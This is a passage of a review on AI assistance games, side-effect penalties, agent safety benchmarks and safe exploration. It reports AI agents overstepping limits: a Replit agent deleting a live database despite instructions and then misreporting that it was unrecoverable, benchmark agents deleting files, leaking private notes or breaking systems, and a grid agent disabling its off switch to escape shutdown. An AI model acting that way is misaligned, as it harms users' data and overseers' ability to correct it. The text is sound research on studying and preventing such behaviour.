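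*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) removes much of this restriction. It defines a "conversational assistance game", in which the shared reward is the value of the final result minus the user's effort in reading and writing messages. Its system, REVOIR, uses a language model to write several guesses at the user's intent (five in one experiment) and to score how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and asks one only if the expected improvement in the result outweighs the added effort.

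Suppose a user asks an assistant to order a birthday cake and is equally likely to want chocolate or vanilla. The right flavour is worth 10 points and the wrong one 4, so ordering immediately is worth 7 on average. If answering a question takes effort worth 1 point, asking about the flavour is worth 10 − 1 = 9. Asking whether the cake is for a son or a daughter might remove just as much uncertainty, but if the answer doesn't affect the order, asking is worth only 7 − 1 = 6. A system that only tried to gain as much information as possible would rate the two questions equally.

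The best choice also depends on what happens after a mistake. If the user can correct a wrong order before anyone bakes the cake, and a correction loses 1 point, ordering first is worth 10 − 0.5 = 9.5, so the assistant shouldn't ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this on ambiguous factual questions with a small Llama model. When users could correct an answer, REVOIR needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while every other method needed more.

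Another test of REVOIR used a simulated kitchen, where users had hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk. With a few example users in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. On the factual questions, ordinary reasoning models asked for less clarification as their reasoning effort increased, apparently because they spent the extra effort on the answer.

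REVOIR has no training stage, looks only one question ahead, and has so far helped only simulated users. Its probabilities come from a language model rating its own guesses, and all of those guesses may be wrong.

| System | Explicit estimate of the user's goal | Acts to learn the goal | Trained on more than one turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR-GATE | No | Yes, but doesn't decide when | Yes |
| CollabLLM | No | Yes | Yes |
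| CLIPS | Yes | No | No, it plans during use |
| REVOIR | Yes | Yes | No, it plans during use |

The mathematics of assistance games is therefore still used mainly in systems that plan as they go, while researchers who train language models study the same question with other methods. Other 2026 work on assistance games has not connected the two approaches. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use building blocks as their main example, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove theorems about repeated games. AssistanceZero did combine a learned estimate of the goal with training over whole games, but it did so in Minecraft.

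### Helping without inferring the goal

An assistant might help a person without knowing her goal by increasing her empowerment, meaning how much her actions can influence what happens next. Vivek Myers and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as an alternative to inferring rewards, and *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies it to programming.

The training method, called Empower, starts with code that people have written. From a given point in a program, it takes the longest continuation to which a language model assigns a combined probability above a threshold. If the next five tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3, the running product is 0.83 after four tokens and 0.25 after five. With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant learns to write four tokens and stop. The programmer doesn't have to type the predictable code, but still makes the less predictable decision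 herself.

This approach has none of the three features because it doesn't estimate a goal. It avoids errors from a wrong model of what the user wants, and it needs no human ratings. But predictable text isn't always what the user wants. If most programmers convert text to lower case before splitting it into words, an assistant trained this way might do so too. CollabLLM avoided that mistake by asking.

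*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (2025), by Nguyen and colleagues, studies when an agent should hand control to an expert. The agent should ask for help sparingly, and it has to learn when to ask without meeting the expert during training. This problem is related to the assistance game but isn't a version of it, because the agent is unsure whether it can do the task, not what somebody wants. For example, a household robot could know exactly which vase its owner wants moved and still need her to carry it.

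### Are preferences the right target?

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues argue that AI systems should not aim to satisfy preferences at all. Both also worked in the older programme, Zhi-Xuan on CLIPS and REVOIR, and Carroll on the model of changing preferences that included Bob.

They argue in part that some values have no common scale. Suppose a woman can't decide between careers in law and music. If she valued them equally, an extra $100 a year for practicing law should settle the matter, but it doesn't. A reward function can't represent this, because it gives each career a number, and any bonus would break a tie. A robot could still fit a reward function to her choices, but that function would rank the two careers when she doesn't.

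Preferences also don't reveal the reasons behind them. Two people may both prefer to return a lost wallet, one out of honesty and the other out of fear of being caught, and they may behave differently when nobody is watching. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues add that rational choice theory doesn't determine which preferences deserve to be satisfied. It treats a cruel or manipulated preference like any other if it is consistent with the rest.

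They propose aligning each system with standards that suit its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and having the people affected negotiate those standards. A good accountant, for instance, follows her client's wishes within professional rules the client didn't write.

If they are right, the older results on identifiability and the assistance game wrongly assume that a person has one true reward function. Someone with incomparable values has no such function, so more data would not bring a robot closer to it. A better model of human mistakes wouldn't help either, because having incomparable values isn't a mistake.

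The objection is much weaker for small tasks. A person who wants dinner usually has preferences about it, and REVOIR tries to infer the intent behind one request, not everything its user values. Even under role standards, a good assistant still has to find out what the user wants within the rules. The people who negotiate the standards will also disagree, which brings back the problem of combining their preferences.

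### Instructions as evidence and as orders

OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave, now resembles an assistance game in that it treats instructions as evidence about something the model can't observe directly. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models must "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive". The Spec treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that conversations and memories should also inform the model's understanding of people's intentions.

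日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes an example from the new text. A user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks it to order a lava cake. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait before deciding, because ordering without comment would ignore the earlier request and refusing would give it too much weight. Asking would probably also be the best choice under REVOIR's calculation, since the evidence conflicts and a question is little trouble. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what the model should do in difficult cases.

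The similarity ends when the model is confident that it knows better. In the off-switch game, a machine that was 98% sure of its action stopped deferring to a person who sometimes made mistakes, which the Spec doesn't allow. OpenAI, quoted by Mowshowitz, warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If GPT predicts that a user will regret sending an angry email, it can say so, but it must not treat its prediction as a decision the user has already made. 日本時事新聞 reports that GPT must also cooperate when authorised people want to correct it or shut it down, because its judgement may be wrong even when it is confident. This approach is closer to Nayebi's separate reward for deference than to deference derived from uncertainty.

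An assistance game also has one human and one shared reward, while the Spec ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. No instruction in a conversation can override the Spec's highest-level rules, so the model should refuse a request to break one even if the request is strong evidence of what the user wants.

OpenAI's Model Spec addresses the question behind assistance games but doesn't use their method, since it contains no reward function or probabilities that would make it a solution to an assistance game. The resemblance doesn't show that OpenAI took the idea from assistance games, because good human assistants have always looked for the intention behind an instruction. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec and is exploring new ways to train them.

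In some ways, the Spec is closer to the proposal in *Beyond Preferences*. It sets standards for the role of an assistant, and one of its five values, care, includes following the social and professional norms of a situation. But OpenAI writes these standards itself and does not yet negotiate them with the public, though Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company is asking people where they disagree with the balance it has struck.

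## Side effects, from grid worlds to software agents

People who ask an assistant for coffee don't usually add that it shouldn't break a vase while getting it. The assistant can try to infer such unstated wishes, or its designer can penalise it for changing more of the world than the task requires. In a 2021 interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind called the penalty approach "minimalistic value alignment". She hoped that a general rule against large impacts would be easier to write down than everything people value, and would still prevent catastrophes.

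A flat ban on irreversible actions would be too strict, since nobody can make an omelette without breaking eggs. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, therefore subtract an impact penalty from the reward:

total reward = task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state).

Here d measures how far the world has moved from some baseline, and β sets how heavily that change is penalized. The penalty for breaking a vase should exceed the 2 points that the coffee robot saves by squeezing past it, while the penalty for breaking eggs should be less than the reward for an omelette. The designer has to choose both the distance measure and the baseline.

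### Lost states and lost abilities

Earlier methods asked whether the agent could still get back to its starting state. By that measure, breaking one vase is as bad as breaking a hundred, because either one makes the return impossible. Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues proposed, looks at every state the world could be in:

d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0).

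R(x; s) is the reachability of state s from state x. It is 0 if the agent can't get from x to s, and γᴺ if the quickest route takes N steps, where γ is a discount factor of at most 1. The penalty counts only losses of reachability, so the agent gets no credit for making a state easier to reach.

Suppose the coffee robot's world has 100 states, the vase is whole in 50 of them, and γ is 1. Once the vase breaks, the robot can never reach those 50 states again, so d is 0.5. With β = 10 and the penalty applied once, a short trip that breaks the vase loses 5 points. Half the short trips break it, so short trips average 6 − 2.5 = 3.5 points, and the robot takes the long way, which earns 4. If γ is 0.99 and somebody can mend the vase in ten steps, the states with a whole vase become only about 10% less reachable, and the penalty is much smaller.

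Relative reachability penalises breaking two vases more than breaking one, but not twice as much. If the 100 states divide equally among the four combinations of whole and broken vases, breaking one vase gives a d of 0.5 and breaking both gives 0.75. Each further vase adds half as much as the one before, so the penalty does little to deter an agent from breaking a tenth.

Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, preferred to measure what the agent could still achieve. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, start from the assumption that designers will get the reward wrong and correct it later. If a factory robot has already broken an expensive machine, the correction comes too late. The robot should therefore keep its ability to pursue other goals, since one of them may turn out to be the right one. Their method, attainable utility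 preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions and defines

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where Qᵢ(s, a) is the most that the agent could earn from auxiliary reward i if it took action a in state s and then pursued i as well as possible. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing, which researchers call a no-op.

For example, suppose a shortcut gains a robot 1 point but breaks a vase. One auxiliary reward is for arranging flowers, and the robot could earn 4 points from it before the vase breaks but only 1 afterwards. The penalty is the difference, 3. With a weight of 0.5, the shortcut is worth 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5, so the robot walks around the vase.

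Turner and colleagues also divide the penalty by the total auxiliary value of doing nothing, so that the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter. In this example the penalty becomes 3/4, and the weight has to exceed 1.33 before the robot walks round. The method doesn't determine the right weight. Krakovna advised starting with a weight so high that the agent does nothing, then lowering it until the agent does something useful. She called this ad hoc, because a designer who lowers the weight in large steps may skip the range where the agent is both useful and careful.

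Surprisingly, the auxiliary rewards need not have anything to do with vases. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, using 30 by default, and as few as five were enough to prevent a side effect in a small grid. Their explanation is that a big change, such as wedging a crate in a corner, affects how well the agent can achieve almost any goal.

They tested AUP on five small grids, each with one side effect to avoid. The table shows which agents got the best possible outcome.

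| Side effect to avoid | Ordinary agent | Relative reachability | AUP, learned by trial | AUP, planning with a perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bumping into a person | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disabling the off switch | No | No | No | Yes |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back in danger | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

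In the off-switch grid, the agent shuts down unless it disables the switch within two steps. Relative reachability doesn't penalise disabling the switch, because doing so makes more states reachable. AUP counts gains as well as losses, so it treats escaping shutdown as a large impact. This gives an agent a reason to leave its switch alone even when it isn't uncertain about human preferences, as it had to be in the off-switch game. But the version that learned by trial and error failed, because it compared disabling the switch now with waiting one step, after which it could still disable the switch. The successful version looked nine steps ahead using a perfect model of the grid.

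Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains also discourages the agent from improving anything beyond its task. The table makes AUP look more distinctive than it is. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used the same baseline and also penalised gains.

### What to compare with

Choosing the baseline was the harder decision. Krakovna and colleagues tried three baselines, and each can give an agent an incentive for unwanted behavior.

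| Baseline | The agent compares the world with | What this can encourage |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | How things were at the start | Stopping other people from changing anything |
| Inaction | How things would be now if it had never acted | Undoing its own success |
| Stepwise inaction | How things would be if it had skipped its latest action | Leaving its own mess behind |

A tiny simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer, shows the trouble with using the starting state as a baseline. The agent's task is only to reach a goal square. But once the customer eats the sushi, the agent can't reach any state in which the dish still exists, so both relative reachability and the attainable-utility measure led it to take the sushi off the belt. On a scale where 1 is the best performance and 0 is this interference, agents with either penalty scored 0, worse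 than the 0.8 scored by an agent with no impact penalty.

The inaction baseline avoids this, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. In another grid, however, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so it counts as a deviation from the baseline for as long as it stays whole. With many versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

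Under stepwise inaction, a saved vase becomes part of the new baseline, so the agent has no reason to destroy it. However, this baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt and it breaks two steps later, the broken vase is by then part of the baseline, so the agent has to simulate what would follow from each action if it then did nothing. With that correction, relative reachability and attainable utility both passed the restaurant, vase and box tests in the 2018 paper.

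Krakovna later changed her mind about stepwise inaction. In the AXRP interview, she described a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. Once the door is open, the baseline is an open door, so the robot is penalized for closing it, even though wind or burglars may come in. The plain inaction baseline handles the door correctly, since the door would have stayed closed without the robot. But people want the robot to undo the opened door and not the vase rescue, because of what they were trying to achieve. Krakovna suggested leaving the vase to the task reward, which could reward the robot for every moment the vase is whole instead of once for the rescue. She wasn't sure that this was feasible, and agreed that it would be difficult to specify all the good consequences of something like a cure for cancer.

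In a later paper, she derived a penalty much like relative reachability from the idea that people may set the agent other tasks in the same place, such as putting flowers in the vase for a dinner party. She also defined interference as any departure from the baseline policy by an agent with no task reward. Her proof that the method avoids interference covers only environments where nothing happens by chance. If a person has a 10% chance of walking in and eating the sushi, the agent should leave it alone when the person comes and shouldn't destroy it when the person doesn't, but an average over the two cases can't capture both requirements.

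### Why the programme stalled

Computing relative reachability exactly requires knowing how reachable each state is from every other. Krakovna and colleagues wrote that this is intractable in anything more complex than a grid world. A folder of 100 files, each present or deleted, has about 10³⁰ states. AUP scales better because it learns one value function for each auxiliary reward. Turner and colleagues later applied it to SafeLife, a game with moving patterns of coloured cells. The agent earned reward for destroying red patterns and learned to spare fragile green ones that weren't part of its task reward. In 2021, SafeLife was still the most complex test of an impact measure that Krakovna knew of. She said the field lacked even basic tests in more realistic settings, such as a simulated room with a vase.

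Doing nothing is also hard to define outside a grid. If a driver does nothing on a winding road, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues observe that, under the stepwise baseline, a self-driving car could spill coffee on its seats without penalty, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Following the road would be a better baseline, but it is specific to driving, and the aim was a penalty that works for any task.

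A deeper problem is deciding which changes the penalty should count. Returning every air molecule in a room to its old position is impossible, and nobody wants it. Spilling a bucket of water into a swimming pool matters only if the water was special. Krakovna concluded that a useful impact measure probably can't be independent of human values. She hoped that a trained agent's own concepts, such as "vase" and "red", would supply the right level of detail. But if the designer has to learn what people care about before defining impact, an impact penalty loses much of its advantage over learning the reward. The remaining advantage she saw, with some uncertainty, was that a separate penalty would be easier to inspect.

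Outsiders came to similar conclusions. The essay *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* calls for guarantees before an agent first acts in the real world, and for methods that work when the agent can't see everything. It adds that methods must still allow the large effects some tasks require. Osogami's *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) still describes impact measures as limited to relatively simple environments such as grid worlds, mainly because they require an observable state.

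The programme's two best-known authors moved on to other work. *Victoria Krakovna*, her profile for a research training programme, lists side effects under past research. Her current work includes testing whether models would scheme against their developers. Turner, now at Google DeepMind, worked on impact measures from 2018 to June 2022, stopping before ChatGPT appeared. In October 2024 he wrote that he had expected advanced AI to come from robotics and reinforcement learning and to take longer, and that his old examples now seemed quaint. He thought a robot built on a language model would be unlikely to smash the vases to clean a room faster if it knew its owner wanted the room clean, though it might break one by misjudging its own movements. He thought AUP might still be useful for language-model agents, but added that perhaps people could just ask an agent to check with them before doing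 anything drastic.

Work on robots continued under different assumptions. Sandhya Saisubramanian, who leads a group at Oregon State, treats side effects mainly as gaps in what a system knows. In Boston, for instance, self-driving cars programmed not to hit obstacles stopped for seagulls that refused to move. The goal was right, but the programmers hadn't anticipated the seagulls. She, Shlomo Zilberstein and others developed an approach in which the agent learns from human feedback which effects are harmful. It gives priority to its task, but can give up a limited amount of task performance, called slack, to avoid harm. If the coffee robot can score at most 6 points and has a slack of 2, it can choose the safest route worth at least 4 and go round the vase. A slack of 1 is too small for that detour. In 2024 she and Pulkit Rustagi extended this approach to teams of robots whose actions are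 harmless separately but harmful together. Their method works out how much each robot contributed to the damage, and they reported less damage in simulation.

This research does not need a universal baseline because people tell the agent what counts as harm. It still uses the mathematics of MDPs, but it is no longer meant to protect against harms that nobody has thought of.

### Agents that delete things

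In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies, even though he had told it to make no further changes. It then reported that the data couldn't be restored, but he recovered it. Replit apologised and announced that it would keep test databases separate from live ones. An impact penalty depends on correctly identifying what can be undone, which this agent evidently failed to do.

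Researchers soon began to measure such failures systematically. *OS-Harm* (Kuntz, Duzan and colleagues, 2025) has 150 tasks for agents that operate a computer through its screen, using programs such as an email client, a code editor and a browser. The tasks cover deliberate misuse by the user, attacks hidden in what the agent reads, and misbehaviour by the model itself. The last category is closest to the old side effects problem, because nobody intends harm. The tested models, including o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, occasionally took unsafe actions. A language model judged the results, and its safety verdicts matched human ones fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.79, where 1 is perfect.

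"Occasionally" becomes "usually" in Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Just Do It!?*, a paper from the ICLR conference. They define blind goal-directedness as a tendency to pursue the user's goal regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. Their 90 tasks run on a virtual Ubuntu computer, where an agent can take up to 15 steps, and divide equally into three kinds:

- The request sounds harmless, but the context makes it harmful. One agent had to share an agenda with colleagues and sent them the private notes in the same document.
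- The request is ambiguous. A user asks the agent to run a script that tidies a folder, and the folder contains two scripts. Agents often picked one by its name without reading it, and it deleted every file.
- The request is contradictory or impossible. One user wants 20,000 GB of a 54 GB disk set aside as extra memory. After failing through the normal menus, some agents tried more powerful commands and left the computer unable to start.

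Deleting the files is a side effect in the original sense, since tidying a folder doesn't require emptying it. The agenda is a borderline case. Some of the contradictory requests are harmful only because the agent obeyed them.

Shayegani and colleagues recorded how often each model pursued the goal blindly and how often it completed the harmful course of action. They then repeated the tests with an instruction to pause and reflect on the context before each step.

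| Model, from Shayegani and colleagues | Blind pursuit | Harm completed | Blind pursuit, told to reflect | Harm completed, told to reflect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 57.7% | 82.1% | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 88.8% | 17.7% | 77.7% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5 | 85.5% | 45.5% | 61.1% | 29.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.4% | 54.1% | 44.4% | 31.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63.3% | 38.9% | 21.1% | 14.4% |
| Average of all nine models | 80.8% | 41.3% | 61.4% | 27.3% |

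The small Llama model did less damage mainly because it wasn't capable enough to finish the tasks. Shayegani and colleagues refined their tasks in pilot runs until the tasks reliably brought out the problem, so the 80.8% average doesn't estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. All nine models are also old by late-2026 standards. A language model also judged these runs, with hints about what to look for in each task. It agreed with the majority of three human judges on 93.75% of the 48 runs checked, all of which were by a single model.

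The transcripts bear on Turner's doubts about the vase-breaking robot. In one run, o4-mini had to protect some files by giving every user full access to them. It wrote that this was insecure and named a safer setting, but typed the insecure command anyway. Claude Sonnet 4 described the oversized disk request as unsafe and unrealistic, but went ahead because the user had asked for it. Both models recognized the problem, so Turner seems to have been too quick to assume that a system which understands a request will also carry it out sensibly. The evidence better supports his suggestion that people could ask an agent to be careful, at least for some models. The instruction to reflect cut blind pursuit by two thirds for Claude Opus 4, but by only about a seventh for DeepSeek-R1.

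Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, use a narrower definition. They count only unsafe behaviour that departs from what the user intended, follows from an innocent request, and isn't a slip such as clicking the wrong button. In their main example, the user wants a new account with limited privileges, but the agent changes the login rules for the whole machine, which makes every account easier to attack. They found hundreds of harmful behaviours, including some by Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model than any in the previous table. People or automated evaluators decided what the user would have accepted.

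### Labels instead of penalties

These benchmarks use language models, rather than an impact penalty, to judge from a record of the agent's actions whether it caused harm. This avoids the problems with the air molecules and the bucket of water, because a language model can already distinguish changes people care about, such as changes to their files, from those they don't, such as changes to the order of bytes on a disk. It also means that the definition of harm is now implicit in the model, and nobody can write it down as an equation.

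In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (October 2026), Kovalenko and Redchych measure side effects without a judge. They built a simulated office where an agent can use 18 tools for email, contacts, tasks and a calendar. The designer labels every tool with one of four effects, and each label has a rule.

| Effect | Example | Rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pure | Work out the date of next Friday | Don't call it if you already know the answer |
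| Read | Find an event | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write | Move an event | Read the current version first |
| Destructive | Delete an event, send an email | Propose it and wait for the user to agree |

Sending an email counts as destructive because the sender can't undo it once people have read it. Another label records whether using a tool twice has the same result as using it once, which is true of moving a meeting to Friday but not of sending an invitation. A program can then replay the agent's actions and check that the agent got permission for every destructive one, didn't repeat any that shouldn't be repeated, and read before it wrote.

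Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B had these policies in its instructions but still deleted or sent things without permission 94 times in the main test. Kovalenko and Redchych then fine-tuned it on correct examples. Its success rate rose from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of task, from 52% to 81% on unfamiliar ones, and from 74% to 83% in an online shop whose tools it had never seen. Asking permission transferred less well. Without labels in the tool descriptions, the model had learned to ask based on the names of particular tools, and it asked much less reliably in the shop. Adding the labels helped only a little.

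The paper cites Krakovna's work as an earlier form of the same concern but uses none of its mathematics. Labels avoid both obstacles that stopped the impact penalties, because the checker needs neither a list of possible states nor an estimate of what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. But a label describes only the tool, whatever the situation. Deleting a duplicate photograph and deleting the only copy of a thesis get the same label, although relative reachability would rate the second as far worse. An agent that asks permission for both may annoy its user, who may then start to agree without reading.

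Other projects address parts of the same problem. Kovalenko and Redchych describe AppWorld, which runs agents in nine simulated apps and checks the final databases for changes nobody asked for. This check resembles the starting-state baseline, and suits a simulation where the agent causes most of the changes. They also mention a system that blocks actions which are hard to reverse, much as a shield does in robotics. Even strong models need such safeguards, because they can repeat an action, such as a payment, that should happen only once. In a 2026 study that they cite, frontier agents repeated an action in 56–74% of cases where they couldn't tell whether the first attempt had worked or the request had arrived twice.

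The attainable-utility formula has one notable successor. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies the penalty to language-model agents, replacing the auxiliary values with scores from other models.

### Side effects in the Model Spec

In 2025, OpenAI addressed the problem with written guidance in its Model Spec on the side effects of an agent's actions. A model should prefer steps that cause little disruption and are easy to reverse, and should tell the user about effects that are hard to notice or undo. This guidance serves much of the purpose of the impact penalties, but relies on the model's judgement instead of d and has no fixed β. It also avoids the perverse incentives that the baselines created, because a model that understands what shopping involves will close the front door and will not interfere with the sushi.

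The October 2026 version of the Spec still expects a model to stop and check before some actions. In one example, a user had earlier asked for protection from impulsive orders, so the model asks before buying a lava cake. The unwanted result there would be the order itself, not a side effect of carrying it out. An agent that follows the example perfectly could still delete a database it had mistaken for a test copy, because it would see no reason to ask.

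## Safe exploration in robotics and control

A software agent can practise safely on a copy of a database, but a robot has to practise in a simulator that gets friction, delays and soft objects wrong. If it keeps learning in the real world, it may break something before it has learned not to. Safe exploration researchers try to prevent this. They mostly avoid the question of what counts as harm, which stalled work on impact penalties, because the designer specifies harm as either a numerical cost or a set of forbidden states.

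### Staying safe on average

The usual formulation is the constrained MDP, the subject of a 1999 textbook by Eitan Altman. It adds a cost for each step and a budget, d, to an ordinary MDP. The agent has to

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where J_r(π) is the expected total reward of policy π and J_c(π) is its expected total cost.

Suppose a hospital's delivery robot can take a fast route, with a reward of 10 and a cost of 4, or a slow one, with a reward of 6 and a cost of 1. The cost measures how much the robot gets in people's way, and the budget is 2. If the robot takes the fast route with probability p, its expected cost is 1 + 3p, which reaches the budget at p = 1/3. Its expected reward is then 6 + 4/3 = 7.33, the highest possible within the budget. The best policy here is random, whereas an ordinary finite MDP always has a best policy that is deterministic.

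The Lagrangian method finds such policies by moving the constraint into the objective, with a multiplier λ:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ × (J_c(π) − d).

The multiplier λ sets how much reward is subtracted for each unit of cost. At λ = 4/3, the fast route scores 10 − 4 × 4/3 = 4.67 and the slow one 6 − 4/3 = 4.67, so the robot can mix them freely. The fast route scores higher if λ is lower, and the slow one does if λ is higher. This λ is also the amount that each unit of extra budget adds to the best possible reward, so raising the budget from 2 to 2.3 adds 0.3 × 4/3 = 0.4.

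A learner doesn't know the right λ in advance, so it raises λ when its cost is over the budget and lowers λ when its cost is under. Suppose λ starts at 1 and each adjustment is half the difference between the cost and the budget. At this λ, the fast route is worth 6 and the slow one 5, so the robot takes the fast route and goes 2 over the budget, which raises λ to 2. The slow route is now worth 4 and the fast one 2, so the robot takes the slow route twice, and λ falls to 1.5 and then back to 1. The robot repeats this cycle forever. It takes the fast route a third of the time, as it should, but it never settles on the best policy.

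Theorists are still working on this problem. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) studies guarantees for the learner's latest policy rather than an average over all its policies. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, avoid using an adjustable penalty weight. They add the running total of past violations to the state and change the reward by the difference in a potential that depends on this total. As in potential shaping, the intermediate terms cancel, so the overall change in reward depends only on the final total. They prove that both the regret and the total violation grow roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so the average violation per step falls to about a tenth when there are a hundred times as many steps.

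The total violation from the robot's cycle depends on how it is counted. In *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish soft violation, where an episode below the budget can offset one above it, from hard violation, where it can't. If the robot repeats its fast, slow, slow cycle for 300 trips, its soft violation is zero, but its hard violation is 200 because each of the 100 fast trips goes 2 over the budget. Zhou and colleagues prove bounds on both totals, but warn that these "do not imply per-episode safety during learning".

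Even zero hard violation would not protect everyone in the hospital. If the robot chooses its route at random before each trip, with a one-third chance of the fast one, its expected cost is exactly 2 every time and both measures are zero, but a third of its trips still cost 4. That may be acceptable if the cost stands for brief delays in a corridor, but not if a cost of 4 means the robot knocks someone over. *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026) makes the same objection about driving, where a car has to keep a safe distance at every moment, not just on average.

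In *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026) therefore limit the cost of every step. An action is safe only if its own cost is within the limit and every state it might lead to also has a safe action. The second condition rules out actions that stay within the limit but could leave the agent with no safe next action. They also show that such constraints can make learning easier, because the agent has less to learn if it never enters the more unpredictable parts of its environment. But the agent does not know at first which actions are safe, so it exceeds the limit on some steps while it learns.

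### Checking each action

Other methods put a safety filter between the learner and the robot. The filter checks each action the learner proposes and replaces any that could lead to an unsafe state.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, took their filter, the shield, from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct. For a robot that must never run out of charge away from its charger, the method works like this:

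1. The designer writes the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or never happen.
2. The designer supplies a model of the parts of the world that matter to the rule, here the robot's distance from the charger and its remaining charge.
3. A program marks every state that breaks the rule. It then marks every state in which no action is sure to avoid the marked ones, and repeats this until it finds no more.
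4. While the robot learns, the shield allows only actions that keep it out of the marked states.

Suppose the robot is five steps from the charger and has enough charge for six. A step away from the charger would leave it six steps away with charge for five, so the shield blocks that step. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a shield that can be placed either before the learner, where it provides a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the learner, where it corrects only actions that would break the rule.

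A control barrier function suits machines that move continuously. It gives each state a number h, which is positive where the machine is safe and falls to zero at the edge of danger. In one common version, the filter accepts an action only if

h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) × h(current state),

where α is between 0 and 1. Let h be a robot's distance from a vase, and let α be 0.2. From a metre away, the robot may move 20 cm closer, then 16 cm, then 12.8 cm, so it slows down and never arrives. If the learner proposes a 50 cm move, the filter picks the nearest command that it can accept, which is 20 cm. This calculation is fast enough to run while the robot moves.

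The designer needs an h for which some available action always satisfies the inequality. A heavy robot at full speed can't stop within 20 cm, so the distance alone is not a valid barrier function for it. Finding a valid h is hard for complex robots, as Li (2026) notes in *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, a master's thesis from Washington University in St. Louis.

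Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes a suitable function instead of asking the designer to guess one. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, state its central equation as

V(s) = min{ℓ(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a))}.

Here ℓ(s) is the current safety margin, which is negative once a failure has happened, and f(s, a) is the state that follows action a. V(s) is the smallest margin the robot will have from now on if it acts to keep that minimum as large as possible.

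Suppose a robot rolls towards the vase at 3 cells per step, and braking lowers its speed by 1 at each step. It travels 2 cells, then 1, then stops. If it starts 4 cells from the vase, it stops 1 cell short, so V = 1. If it starts 2 cells away, it overshoots by 1, so V = −1. Its current margin is still 2, but it can no longer avoid hitting the vase. A filter based on V has to take over before the robot reaches such a state. *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* (2025) explains that with disturbances such as gusts of wind, the calculation becomes a game against an opponent who always picks the worst disturbance.

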